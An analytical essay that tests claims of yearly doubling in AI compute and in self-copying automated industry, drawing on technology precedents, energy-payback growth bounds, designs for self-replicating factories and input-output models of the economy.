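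Forecasts of any one price remain imprecise. Using solar data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they projected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test on six energy technologies in which every method, whether based on experts or on trends, tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

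### The growth of whole economies

Claim B concerns an entire industrial system, so its closest comparison is the growth of whole economies, which has been far slower. At 3% a year, the world economy doubles in 23 years. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for three decades, one of the fastest long runs of any large country, and still took about seven years to double.

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that this record is too short to judge from. He describes human history as a sequence of growth modes, each with a roughly steady doubling time. The human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth became about 250 times faster with the move to farming and about 65 times faster again with the move to industry. Another jump of similar size would reduce the doubling time to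 between three weeks and three months.

Claim B would cut the doubling time from 15 years to one, a 15-fold acceleration that is much smaller than either of the earlier jumps. But two transitions are a very small sample, and estimates of output in prehistory are mostly guesses based on population. The sequence also gives no mechanism that would determine the size or date of the next jump. The earlier jumps are a good reason to doubt that growth must stay at 3% a year, but they give little reason to expect any particular new rate.

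### Which precedents hold up

Several quantities have doubled at least once a year for more than a brief period. Their usefulness as comparisons for AI compute depends on what each measured and how its growth began.

| Precedent | How long it doubled at least yearly | Main weakness as a precedent for claim A |
|---|---|---|
| Components on leading chips | 16 years (1959 to 1975) | Measures one chip, not a total |
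| Mobile phones | 7 years (1980 to 1987) | Started near zero |
| Genome sequencing | 7 years (2008 to 2015) | Driven mainly by falling prices |
| US planes, tanks and synthetic rubber | A few years, ending with the war | Took over existing factories and workers |
| Quadruped robots | 3 years (2022 to 2025) | Started from a few thousand a year |
| Electric car sales | 1 year (2020 to 2021) | Slowed at once |

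Genome sequencing is the strongest of these cases because its worldwide total grew faster than claim A requires. No total in the table kept up its growth rate for ten years, and none started near the $196 billion that buyers spent on AI chips in 2025.

Part of the growth in claim A can come from better chips, however, so the amount of equipment doesn't have to double every year. If performance per watt keeps growing 1.34× a year, the power capacity of AI data centres has to grow about 1.5× a year, or 55-fold in a decade. Solar power is the best precedent for growth at that rate. Epoch AI's 2024 report estimated that an H100 needs 1,700 watts at peak, including its share of cooling and other equipment. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would therefore need at most 34 gigawatts, and less in practice because newer chips are more efficient. Solar capacity was similar in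 2010, at 40 gigawatts, and took 14 years to grow 50-fold.

Claim A thus requires AI data centres to double every 21 months, moderately faster than the 30-month doubling that solar began from about the same size. A gigawatt of data centre, including its chips, also costs many times more than a gigawatt of solar panels, so matching solar's growth in gigawatts would take a far larger increase in spending.

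## Calculating the limit set by energy payback

Solar power grew 50-fold in 14 years partly because older power plants supplied energy to make the panels. The self-copying industry in claim B would have no outside energy supply, so its growth would depend on how quickly its power plants generated as much energy as it took to build them.

### Deriving the bound

Let K be the output of an energy system, in units of energy per year, and let P be its energy payback time in years. A plant that produces one unit a year takes P units of energy to build, since it must run for P years to repay them. If the system spends all its output on building more of itself, then

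dK/dt = K/P

and the output grows at the continuous rate g = 1/P. The doubling time is ln 2 · P, or about 0.69P. Other shortages can make growth slower than this, but nothing can make it faster unless energy comes in from outside.

The doubling time is shorter than the payback time because new equipment starts producing energy before the payback period ends. If P is one year, a large solar farm needs a year to produce the energy for a complete copy of itself. But after a month it has produced enough for a twelfth of a copy, and those panels can start producing too.

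Real systems also supply other users, and their equipment wears out. If the system reinvests a share s of its output and loses a fraction d of its equipment each year, the growth rate is

g = s/P − d

Suppose P is one year and 4% of the equipment wears out annually, which corresponds to an average life of 25 years. Reinvesting all the output gives a doubling time of 8.7 months. Reinvesting half gives 18 months, and reinvesting a fifth gives 4.3 years. Reinvesting 4% only replaces what wears out, so the system doesn't grow.

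### Adding delays

Factories use energy to smelt metal and make panels well before the finished plant produces anything. If this lag is L years, the plants that start up today used energy produced L years ago, when output was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). With full reinvestment and no wear, the growth rate therefore satisfies

g · e^(gL) = 1/P

This equation has to be solved numerically. The table gives the resulting doubling times in months.

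| Payback time P | No lag | Six-month lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 years | 13.0 | 16.7 | 19.8 |
| 1 year | 8.3 | 11.8 | 14.7 |
| 6 months | 4.2 | 7.3 | 9.8 |
| 10 days | 0.2 | 1.9 | 3.2 |

With a one-year lag, cutting the payback time from a year to ten days makes doubling only 4.6 times faster, although the payback time falls by a factor of 36. When the payback time is already much shorter than the lag, shortening the lag helps more.

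For yearly doubling, e^(gL) is 2^L, so the longest payback time that allows it is 1.44/2^L years. That is 17 months with no lag, 12 months with a six-month lag and 8.7 months with a one-year lag. Each extra year of lag halves the longest allowable payback time.

*Towards a Sustainable Global Energy Supply Infrastructure* (Kessides and Wade, 2010) uses a similar model. It includes reinvestment and wear, but it spreads construction times around an average instead of giving every plant the same delay, so some plants finish early and start contributing sooner. With a one-year payback time, full reinvestment, no wear and an average construction time of one year, the doubling time is 13.5 months, compared with 14.7 months if every plant takes exactly one year to build.

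### Published payback times

Few studies compare all the main types of power plant using the same method. Kessides and Wade used figures for Japan that the International Energy Agency published in 2002. They assumed that each technology reinvests 20% of its net output and that every plant lasts 30 years.

| Type of plant | Energy payback time | Average construction time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
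| Oil or gas | 0.09 years (about a month) | 4 years | 1.1 years |
| Nuclear | 0.11 years (about six weeks) | 6 years | 1.5 years |
| Coal | 0.15 years (about eight weeks) | 4 years | 1.3 years |
| Hydroelectric | 0.45 years (about five months) | 4 years | 3.3 years |
| Wind | 3.39 years | 1 year | 28.5 years |
| Solar | 4.76 years | 1 year | 82.9 years |

The doubling time for coal appears to be an error, since the paper's own formula and inputs give about 1.6 years.

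Solar capacity grows at the rate g = s/P − d, where s is the share of output reinvested, P is the energy payback time in years, and d is the share of capacity lost to wear each year. Reinvesting a fifth of output with a payback time of 4.76 years adds 4.2% to capacity each year, but wear removes 3.3%. Solar did so badly because most of the investment goes into replacing old panels. With a payback time of one year, capacity would double in about four years instead of 80.

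The fossil fuel figures leave out the energy in the fuel. A coal plant generates as much energy as its construction used within eight weeks, but only if mines keep supplying it with coal, so if the fleet grows, coal mining must grow just as fast. The wind and solar figures have no such gap because wind and sunlight don't have to be mined.

Fuel-burning plants also spread their energy use over time. Analysts often report energy return on investment (EROI), the energy a plant delivers over its life divided by the energy used to build and run it. In *Deriving an Improved Dynamic EROI to Provide Better Information for Energy Planners* (Kessides and Wade, 2011), coal and wind both have an EROI of 6. Building a coal plant takes energy equal to only 0.4% of its lifetime output, while mining, shipping and operation take 16.3%. For wind, construction takes 10.6% and operation 6.1%. A coal plant uses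 most of this energy after it starts producing, so its owners have energy to build more plants much earlier than they would with wind. Two technologies with the same EROI can therefore have very different growth limits.

The wind and solar figures were already out of date by 2010. Kessides and Wade cite a review of 119 turbines in which the operating turbines had an average EROI of 19.8. From this they calculated a payback time of 0.98 years and a doubling time of 4.8 years, again with 20% reinvested.

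Estimates for solar have fallen too, but they vary with the type of panel and the location. Bhandari, Collier and colleagues (2015), in *Energy payback time (EPBT) and energy return on energy invested (EROI)*, reviewed research from 2000 to 2013 and adjusted the results to common conditions. Average payback times ranged from 1.0 years for cadmium telluride, a thin-film material, to 4.1 years for single-crystal silicon. Koppelaar (2017) made similar adjustments to 29 studies of silicon panels and found payback times of 3.9 years for single-crystal silicon and 2.9 years for cheaper multi-crystal silicon, according to Resilience's *EROEI estimates show PV to be a fully mature technology*.

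Koppelaar also found that the data in published studies were on average about seven years old. Because solar technology improves quickly, data this old make payback times look too long. Reflective Disequilibrium (2020) reports that by 2020, efficient panels in good locations had an energy payback time of less than a year. Binder gives a figure of about a year for today's large silicon installations.

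### Primary energy and delivered electricity

Studies disagree partly because some count primary energy, which is the energy in fuel before conversion, and others count the electricity delivered to the user. A power station that turns a third of its fuel's energy into electricity uses 3 kilowatt-hours of primary energy for each kilowatt-hour it delivers.

Suppose making a solar panel takes 3,000 kilowatt-hours of primary energy, and the panel delivers 1,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. Under the primary-energy convention, the panel gets credit for the fuel a power station would have burned to produce the same electricity. That is 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year, so the payback time is one year.

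A self-copying solar industry has no fuel to save. It needs to know how much electricity the panel factory would use if it ran entirely on solar power, and that depends on what the 3,000 kilowatt-hours did:

- If power stations burned all the fuel to supply the factory with electricity, the factory used only 1,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and the payback time is still one year.
- If the factory burned all the fuel for heat, and electric heaters replaced it one for one, the factory would need 3,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and the payback time would be three years.

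Most factories use both heat and electricity, so the payback period is usually between one and three years. Dividing primary energy by electricity output gives three years whatever the mix, which is too long for a factory that runs mostly on electricity. The primary-energy convention, used throughout, gives one year and so underestimates the period for a factory that needs a lot of heat. The delivered-electricity figure is the right one for claim B.

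The primary-energy payback time also depends on the efficiency of the grid's power stations. If they turned half their fuel's energy into electricity, the panel would save only 2,000 kilowatt-hours of fuel a year. If making the panel still took 3,000 kilowatt-hours of primary energy, its payback time would rise to 1.5 years, even though the panel would work just as well.

Studies also differ in which equipment they include. Koppelaar's adjusted figures leave out grid connections and the equipment for balancing supply with demand, both of which a self-sufficient system would have to build. IEA PVPS's *Methodological Guidelines on Net Energy Analysis of Photovoltaic Electricity* (2020) recommends using the same system boundary, units and modelling methods when comparing technologies. Few published comparisons between solar and fossil fuels meet that standard, so small differences between them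 mean little.

### When a growing solar industry uses more energy than it yields

If an energy industry has output K and grows at rate g, building new plants takes P · dK/dt = gPK, where P is the energy payback period. Growth therefore uses a fraction gP of the industry's output. If gP is greater than 1, the industry consumes more energy than it produces, even if every plant eventually repays its energy many times over. It can still grow this fast for years if someone else supplies the extra energy.

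The solar industry was in this position in the 2000s. Michael Dale and Sally Benson of Stanford University estimated the whole industry's electricity balance and found that, around 2008, making and installing panels took 75% more energy than all existing panels produced (pv magazine, *New research suggests PV industry is a net electricity producer*, 2013). The balance probably turned positive in 2012. Most of the energy for this expansion came from fossil fuels (Golden, *Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer*, 2013).

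A deficit of 75% means gP was 1.75. Solar capacity grew about 1.5× a year between 2001 and 2010, a continuous rate of 0.41. At that rate, the deficit implies a payback time of about 4.3 years, close to the 4.76 years in the older Japanese data. For the industry to produce a surplus at the same growth rate, payback had to fall below 2.5 years. Dale told SciTechDaily that Germany had about 40% of the installed market despite its modest sunshine, and that panels in sunnier places would repay their energy sooner.

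Wind power went through a similar period. Using the 2002 figures, Kessides and Wade calculated that wind capacity could grow by at most 23% a year, even if all the energy it produced went into building more. But global wind capacity grew by 28% to 42% a year from 1998 to 2002, which they took as proof that fossil fuel and nuclear plants had supplied some of the energy for this growth.

Researchers call this problem "energy cannibalism", because building new plants uses up the output of existing ones. It became an argument against a fast switch to renewable energy. Low-tech Magazine's *How Sustainable Is PV Solar Power* (2015) argued that the industry's cumulative energy balance was still negative, so solar power had so far increased energy use. That is compatible with an annual surplus since 2012. Under steady growth, the annual and cumulative balances are positive under the same condition,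 gP < 1. But when payback times fall or growth slows, the annual balance turns positive first, and the industry then takes years to make up its earlier deficits. Dale and Benson expected it to do so by about 2020.

The deficit was a temporary result of growth and doesn't mean that solar panels waste energy. Solar capacity doubled about every 30 months between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, an industry with a one-year payback time uses about 28% of its energy output to grow and can supply the rest to other users.

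In *Energy return* (Quiggin, 2021), the economist John Quiggin argues that payback periods are irrelevant to energy strategy and that planners should instead compare how much net energy each technology provides per dollar. He allows an exception for a transition so fast that building new plants takes a major part of all energy use.

The fraction gP shows how large that exception is. Jarvis puts the long-run growth of the world's primary energy use at about 2.5% a year in *Energy returns and the long-run growth of global industrial society*. With a one-year payback time, growth at that pace takes only 2.5% of output, and Quiggin's objection holds. Doubling every year would take 69%, which puts Claim B well within the exception.

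### Today's solar panels in a fully automated economy

Binder's 2026 calculation uses the US government's industry tables for 2017 to measure each sector's payback time. This is how long the sector's existing equipment must run to produce the sector's own contribution to a copy of that equipment, including contributions that pass through other industries. For electricity, this is the energy payback time. Binder assumes that robots and computers have replaced all workers and that factories run at the highest rate they could sustain in an emergency. The calculation also leaves out equipment that exists only for people. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* gives offices for managers and cabs for drivers as examples.

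| Sector | Payback with current energy sources | Payback with solar electricity replacing fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 1.57 years |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing equipment | 10 days | 10 days |

The electricity sector's energy payback time is 19 times as long with solar panels as with gas and coal plants. Gas and coal plants need little equipment for their output, and the energy used to supply their fuel is mainly counted in other sectors. Solar panels need no fuel, but almost all the energy they require is used before they start generating. Relying on solar makes electricity by far the slowest sector to reproduce.

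A payback time of 1.57 years limits growth to 0.64 a year, so doubling takes at least 13 months. An all-solar industry using these methods would therefore fall just short of doubling every year, even with no delays and no other shortages. With a six-month lag, doubling would take nearly 17 months. With the one-year payback time of newer installations, yearly doubling is possible with a lag of up to about six months.

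The table's figure of ten days for computing equipment is how long computers must run to do the computing needed to make their replacements. It doesn't mean that chip factories could double their output in ten days, because they also need machine tools, chemicals and electricity from other sectors.

Starting from today's economy, electricity generation would take longer to double than the bound suggests. In Binder's model of the transition to full automation, it takes about four years to double and another two to double again. The industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment, and the factories that would make new equipment also need time to expand.

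### A solar system designed to copy itself

Today's solar panels are heavy mainly because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years, but an industry that doubles every few weeks gains little from that durability. Binder therefore asked how little energy it could take to build a complete solar power system if each part had to last only one year.

The panel in this design is a plastic film about as substantial as the sheeting farmers spread over fields, held down with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so strongly that a thickness of half a micrometre is enough. One layer absorbs visible light and the other infrared.

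Making a square metre of this film takes about 4.1 megajoules. At a sunny site, it receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight over day and night. With 25% efficiency and a further 20% loss from dust, heat and wiring, it delivers 40 watts. Dividing 4.1 million joules by 40 watts gives about 102,000 seconds, so the panel alone repays the energy used to make it in 1.2 days.

The rest of the system takes much more energy to build than the panel. It includes cables, voltage converters, a transmission line and iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron oxide into iron and release it by letting the iron rust again.

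| Distance to users | Payback without storage | Payback with storage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43.1 days | 28.4 days |

Over long distances, adding batteries lowers the total because a line with no storage must carry the whole day's output in a few hours around noon. Such a line needs about 2.5 times as much metal as one that carries the same energy steadily. At 1,000 kilometres with storage, transmission and other electrical equipment take 64% of the energy, batteries 19% and panels 17%.

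Chemistry sets a lower limit on all these figures, because separating metals from their ores takes a minimum amount of energy. At that minimum, the payback time for the 1,000-kilometre system with storage would be 3.4 days. Today's best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the minimum energy, so most of the improvement over current solar power has to come from using less material.

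### Counting the factories

The ten-day figure includes the energy for making panels, wires and batteries, but not for building the factories that make them. A factory's construction energy is spread over decades of output in a slowly growing economy, but when growth is fast, most factories are new, so building them adds much more energy per unit of output.

For example, an aluminium smelting cell designed to last a year takes about 2.6 terajoules to build. Each year it makes 810 tonnes of aluminium, which take about 62 terajoules to produce, so production uses as much energy in about 16 days as building the cell did. If the industry doubles every 13 days, the average age of its equipment is 19 days. Building the cells then adds roughly 85% to the energy needed to produce the aluminium.

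Binder repeated this for 36 processes and found that the total payback time depends on the growth rate:

P = 10.4 + 154g

with P in days and g per day. Faster growth makes the equipment younger and raises P, which in turn slows growth. Combining this with g = 1/P gives a quadratic equation, 154g² + 10.4g = 1, whose solution is g = 0.054 per day. The payback time at that rate is 19 days instead of 10, and the doubling time is 13 days. Adding the time needed to process materials and build factories lengthens doubling to 16 days.

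If the industry reinvests only a fraction s of its output and supplies the rest to other users, the right-hand side of the same equation becomes s instead of 1. The doubling time is then 21 days if the industry reinvests half its output and 44 days if it reinvests a fifth, before accounting for any delays.

### Testing the design's assumptions

No company makes this panel at commercial scale. Laboratory cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency, so 25% for a finished panel is ambitious. But panels account for under two days of the ten-day payback time, so halving their power per square metre would raise it only to about 12 days. The larger risk is that a thin film can't survive outdoors. If the industry had to go back to today's silicon panels, the payback time would be about a year.

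The one-year life matters less for growth. With doubling every 16 days, equipment a year old makes up less than a millionth of the total, so hardly any equipment has time to wear out. Even if everything failed after two months, growth would slow by less than a tenth. Once growth ended, the industry would have to replace the whole system every year, but with a ten-day payback time this would take only about 3% of its output. The evidence for a one-year life is weaker for the batteries, because researchers have tested one of their catalysts for only hundreds of hours. With a simpler catalyst, the batteries would return about 50% of the energy stored in them, instead of 55%.

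The short-lived design may also need more storage. It has about 12 hours, enough for a night but not for several cloudy days. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* objected that the four hours of batteries it assumed were far too little for reliable solar power. Storing three days of output would roughly double the short-lived design's payback time to 20 days.

In the calculation, robots do all the installation. Binder assumed that a one-kilowatt machine would need as many hours for each job as human crews do. The robots would use very little energy compared with the energy needed to produce the materials, so the energy balance would barely change even if they were several times slower. Slower robots could still delay construction, and the calculation doesn't show how an industry would get enough robots.

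The most doubtful assumptions concern delays. The 16-day figure assumes that factories stand next to each other, that materials arrive exactly when needed and that most factories take two to three weeks to build. An AI model, Claude, estimated those construction times and helped with the design, and nobody has built such factories nearly that fast. Binder also tested slower transport and found that the doubling time stays below about a month with delays of up to 12 days at every step of the supply chain. The doubling time is also about a month if factories need as much equipment as today's industries do, instead of the smaller amount in the design.

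Longer delays would change the result much more. If energy were committed a year before the equipment started producing, the lag equation would put the doubling time above three months. Today's projects take even longer. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* reports lead times of two to four years for large transformers and seven to ten years or more for high-voltage lines. Much of that time is spent on permits, legal disputes and waiting lists, before anyone smelts the metal. These waits delay growth but need not slow it afterwards if builders apply for permits early enough. But an industry doubling every few weeks would have to apply for a system millions of times its current size.

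Known reserves of iodine and caesium, both used in the perovskite layers, would run out before the system reached 100 terawatts. That is less than three doublings from 18 terawatts, roughly the world's current energy use. Seawater could supply more iodine, and other perovskites may not need caesium.

For this design, energy payback doesn't rule out doubling in weeks, and that result holds despite large errors in most of the inputs. But an industry may still be unable to double as fast as the two-week energy limit allows, because robots, chips and precision machinery have longer supply chains than plastic film and aluminium wire. The person who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, on an online forum similarly wrote that the whole project shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely one is.

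### Why the bound does not yet limit AI chips

AI chips produce no energy, so they have no energy payback time. The data centres in Claim A draw on a grid that the rest of the economy built, so their power use can grow faster than 1/P, as solar capacity could in the 2000s for the same reason.

The energy needed to build a power supply for AI chips is still small. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need at most 34 gigawatts, about 1% of the world's average electricity use. Under claim A, that demand would grow about 1.5× a year if efficiency kept improving at its recent pace. If new solar plants with a one-year energy payback time met all the growth, building them would take 40% as much energy as the data centres used, or about 14 gigawatts, which the rest of the economy could easily provide.

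After ten years of such growth, the data centres would need about 1,900 gigawatts, and building their next power plants would take another 750. Together, these equal about three-quarters of the world's current electricity use. Drawing the construction energy from the rest of the economy would then have a noticeable effect, and energy payback would start to limit how fast AI could grow.

The limit would be strict for a group of data centres that had to supply all its own energy. If its chips used 80% of the electricity and the other 20% went into building more solar plants with a one-year payback time and a 25-year life, its power supply would double only every 4.3 years. Doubling every year would require a payback time of 3.3 months, or less if the energy needed to make the chips were included.

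Some AI companies already build their own power plants, but they aren't self-sufficient in that sense. SemiAnalysis reports that xAI built a gigawatt-scale plant in Mississippi when Tennessee couldn't provide power in time, and that other developers are turning to gas turbines, engines and fuel cells. Existing factories make this equipment, and existing wells supply the gas. Waiting for a turbine limits these companies much more than repaying the energy used to make it.

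## Calculating how fast automated industry could copy itself

An industry that copies itself has to make steel, machine tools, buildings, chips and robots as well as power plants, and it must also copy the equipment used to make each of these. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest growth that such an economy can sustain, assuming that it reinvests everything it makes and that all its sectors grow at the same pace. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate.

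### A two-sector example

Suppose an economy makes only machines and steel, and uses the same kind of machine for both. One machine in a workshop builds three new machines a year. Each new machine contains 10 tonnes of steel, and a machine in a steel mill makes 15 tonnes a year. A new machine therefore takes four months of machine time in a workshop and eight months in a mill, or one year altogether. This one year is the payback time, so the growth rate is 1 per year and the number of machines doubles every 8.3 months.

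Payback times add up along the supply chain. The workshop accounts for four months and the steel mills for eight, giving a total of 12. Counting only the workshop would give a payback time of four months and a doubling time of 2.8 months, both too short because they leave out the steel. Speeding up one step helps only in proportion to its share of the total. Workshops that ran twice as fast would cut the payback time from 12 months to 10, while mills that ran twice as fast would cut it to eight.

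The economy also needs the right mix of machines. If it has 900, it grows fastest with 300 in workshops and 600 in mills. The workshops can then build 900 machines a year, using exactly the 9,000 tonnes of steel that the mills produce. With 600 in workshops and 300 in mills, the mills would make enough steel for only 450 new machines a year, and three-quarters of the workshop capacity would stand idle. Growth would start at half the maximum rate and speed up as owners put new machines in the mills.

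With more sectors, the same reasoning becomes a set of equations:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the annual output of every sector. For each unit of output, A gives the materials a sector uses up, D the goods it needs to replace worn-out equipment, and B the equipment it must have in place. Output has to cover materials, replacements and new equipment, with nothing left for consumers. The von Neumann growth rate is the only value of g that satisfies the equations with positive output in every sector.

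### Early designs for self-copying factories

Von Neumann also asked whether a machine could build a copy of itself. He imagined one in a "sea" of spare parts, which it would pick out and join by following a tape of instructions. It would then copy the tape for the new machine. The idea works in principle, but the parts are already made, and in a real economy making them is most of the work.

*Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982), from a 1980 NASA summer study, describes a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon, mine the soil and build copies of itself. One of the study team's main concerns was closure, a system's ability to make every material and part it needs. Even a small gap in closure requires large imports as the system grows. A factory that could make only 95% of its own mass would need 5 tons of imports for each 100-ton copy. After ten doublings, total imports would reach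 about 5,100 tons, or 51 times the mass of the original seed.

The team assumed that the lunar factory would take a year to copy itself, partly because earlier studies had used similar figures, according to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). The figure is therefore weaker support for claim B than it first appears. The engineers then checked whether individual machines could work fast enough. The seed would contain about a million parts, so its casting robot would have to make a mould every 30 seconds, according to an appendix to the study, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* argues only that the factory could make the general kinds of part found in most machines, because proving that it could make every part would have taken tens of thousands of hours of work.

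The energy budget, at least, looks ample. The seed would draw 1.7 megawatts, or about 540 megajoules over a year for each kilogram of the copy. That is ten times the energy needed to smelt a kilogram of aluminium, which Binder puts at about 15 kilowatt-hours (54 megajoules).

An industry can also double without any factory copying itself exactly. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) counts a factory as doubled when its mass, energy production and machine production have all doubled. Claim B requires only this looser kind of copying. The factory in that design would still rely on people, though, for guidance and a few parts.

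In 1995, the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed applying the idea on Earth, using colonies of small robots called auxons. These would dig up desert soil, extract metals from it in electric furnaces, and build solar panels and more auxons. The number of auxons would double every three to six months, according to Freitas and Merkle. Lackner and Wendt relied on common elements because extracting rare ones would mean processing much more soil, and the extra energy needed would slow growth. But they didn't list the elements that the robots, furnaces and chip-making plant would contain, so they didn't establish closure.

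In the magazine article *Robot, Build Thyself*, Bass made this growth sound even faster, writing that a colony the size of a football field, doubling every six months, could cover the continent in ten years. Ten years allows 20 doublings, after which the colony would cover only about 5,600 square kilometres, a square 75 kilometres on each side. Covering North America would take about 32 doublings, or 16 years.

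### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson reached a similar growth rate by letting computers take over human jobs in a standard economic growth model. Growth in the model rose from 4.3% a year, which doubles the economy every 16 years, to 45%, which doubles it every 18 months.

Once machines do all the work, the growth rate in this model is

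g = (a + c·p) / (1 − k − c)

General technology improves at rate a (0.01 a year), and computer prices fall at rate p (0.35 a year, which halves them every two years). The other two numbers measure how strongly output depends on ordinary capital (k = 0.5) and on computers, including machine workers (c = 0.27). With these values, g is 0.104/0.23, or 0.45 a year.

Nearly all of this growth depends on computers getting cheaper. If their price stayed constant, the formula would give 0.01/0.23, or 4.3% a year, no faster than before machines took over. Copying alone can't sustain growth in this model because Hanson assumed diminishing returns: doubling every kind of machine raises output only 1.7-fold, whereas doubling the number of factories in von Neumann's model doubles output. Binder cites Hanson's result as consistent with a one-year doubling, but the two calculations reach similar results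 for different reasons, so their agreement is weak evidence for claim B.

Hanson also tested what happens if people keep some jobs, perhaps because customers like being served by a human. With human labour at a fifth of its original weight in production, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of 18. The paper mentions Hanson's earlier projection, based on historical growth, that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, but this has not happened.

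### Comparing a factory's output with its cost

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025), presented as a rough research note, gives two quick estimates of how fast robots could multiply. One compares the value of a factory's equipment with the value it produces each year. The other compares the cost of a robot with the wages of the workers it replaces.

The note's summary table inverts both ratios. It divides annual output by the cost of the equipment, which gives a growth rate instead of a doubling time. The note also lists US manufacturing output in 2022 as $2.6 billion from $5.4 billion of equipment and buildings, but both figures should be in trillions.

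Dividing $5.4 trillion by $2.6 trillion gives a payback time of 2.1 years, which the note uses as the doubling time. But if manufacturers reinvested their output continuously, they would double their equipment in 0.69 × 2.1 years, or about 17 months. If 8% of the equipment wore out each year, doubling would take 21 months.

Davidson and Hadshar adjust their estimated doubling time from two years to "roughly 1 year or less". They expect the benefit of running factories day and night to outweigh the cost of labour, and they expect better management by AI to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. The final figure therefore depends heavily on the benefits of AI management, which nobody has measured at this scale.

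A more basic objection is that the ratio is in dollars, while copying a factory takes physical goods. Manufacturing output includes food, clothes and medicines, which can't be used to build another factory, however valuable they are. The ratio also leaves out mines and power plants, which need a lot of equipment for each dollar of output.

The note is also inconsistent about the initial doubling time for robots, which is "on the order of a year" in the main text but "on the order of a few years" at the end of the appendix. A few years would be too slow for claim B. The longer figure is based partly on the fact that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years, but people built all of those products in an economy that wasn't copying itself.

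### Binder's input-output calculation

Binder solves von Neumann's equations for the whole economy instead of using a single dollar ratio. The data come from input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

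In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder took the values for A from the 2017 US tables, which cover 398 sectors, and the values for B and D from government records of equipment and buildings. Private industry had about $27 trillion of these assets. Binder added about $7 trillion for the roads, water systems and public power plants that industry also needs. Binder then removed human workers, consumers and foreign trade and solved for g.

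If the robots and AI that replace workers cost nothing, g is 0.61 a year for factories running as they do today. It rises to 0.77 if they use their full capacity during existing shifts, to 0.85 if they run day and night with normal stops for maintenance, and to 1.38 if no machine ever stops. Binder expects g for a robot economy to fall between 0.85 and 1.38, because robots could do maintenance faster than people, but tools would still wear out and equipment need to cool.

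The calculation then adds costs that the first step ignored.

| Growth rate per year | Today's operating hours | Day and night, with maintenance | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
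| *Doubling time at this point* | *18 months* | *14 months* | *9 months* |
| With consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| *Doubling time at this point* | *3 years* | *2.2 years* | *1.2 years* |

Binder's headline range of 9 to 14 months comes from the two right-hand columns, before accounting for consumption. Doubling every year requires a continuous growth rate of 0.69 per year. Factories that run day and night just reach that rate, but only if the calculation ignores delays, which average one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Because builders use materials gradually, a six-month average delay corresponds to about a year of construction.

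Binder's tables are also in dollars, but prices matter much less here. In the two-sector example, doubling the price of steel would change the numbers in A and B but not the growth rate, because each machine would still need 10 tonnes. Prices do cause errors when a sector combines unlike products, since a dollar of "machinery" could buy a lathe or a vending machine.

That error seems modest. Using international data with only 45 sectors, Binder found a free-labour growth rate of 0.54 for the United States instead of 0.61, and attributed the gap to the broader categories. The same data give rates from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France, or doubling times of 21 to 12 months. Binder set aside higher results for Ireland and the United Kingdom because of data problems.

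### Why a six-week robot doesn't double industry in six weeks

Binder's $30,000 robot does about $260,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar assume a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. Both payback times compare a robot's price with human wages, so neither is a doubling time for industry.

As with solar equipment, fast growth makes the factory a much larger part of a robot's cost. Suppose $10,000 of a robot's $100,000 price pays for a factory whose cost is spread over ten years. If the number of robots doubles every year and the factory's cost is spread over one year instead, the factory's part rises to $100,000 and the robot's full cost to $190,000. Forethought lengthens its five-month estimate to between one and two years to account for this and for the expense of building factories quickly. It then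 shortens the estimate to about a year or less because AI would replace much of the human design and management work included in a robot's price.

Robots are also a small part of what industry has to copy. US manufacturing employs about 13 million people, so its $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings comes to more than $400,000 per worker. A $30,000 robot that works day and night can replace about four workers, so it costs about $7,500 per worker replaced.

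In Binder's results, the robots' payback time has little effect on how fast the economy grows. With factories running day and night, the economy doubles in 10.5 months if it has to pay for robots and computing, and in 9.8 months if both are free. In the fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output, compared with 17% for machinery and 20% for construction.

In the full calculation, the doubling time lengthens from 10.5 months to 18 months if robots are ten times as expensive and AI uses ten times as much computing. This doesn't support what Binder wrote in August 2026, that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly.

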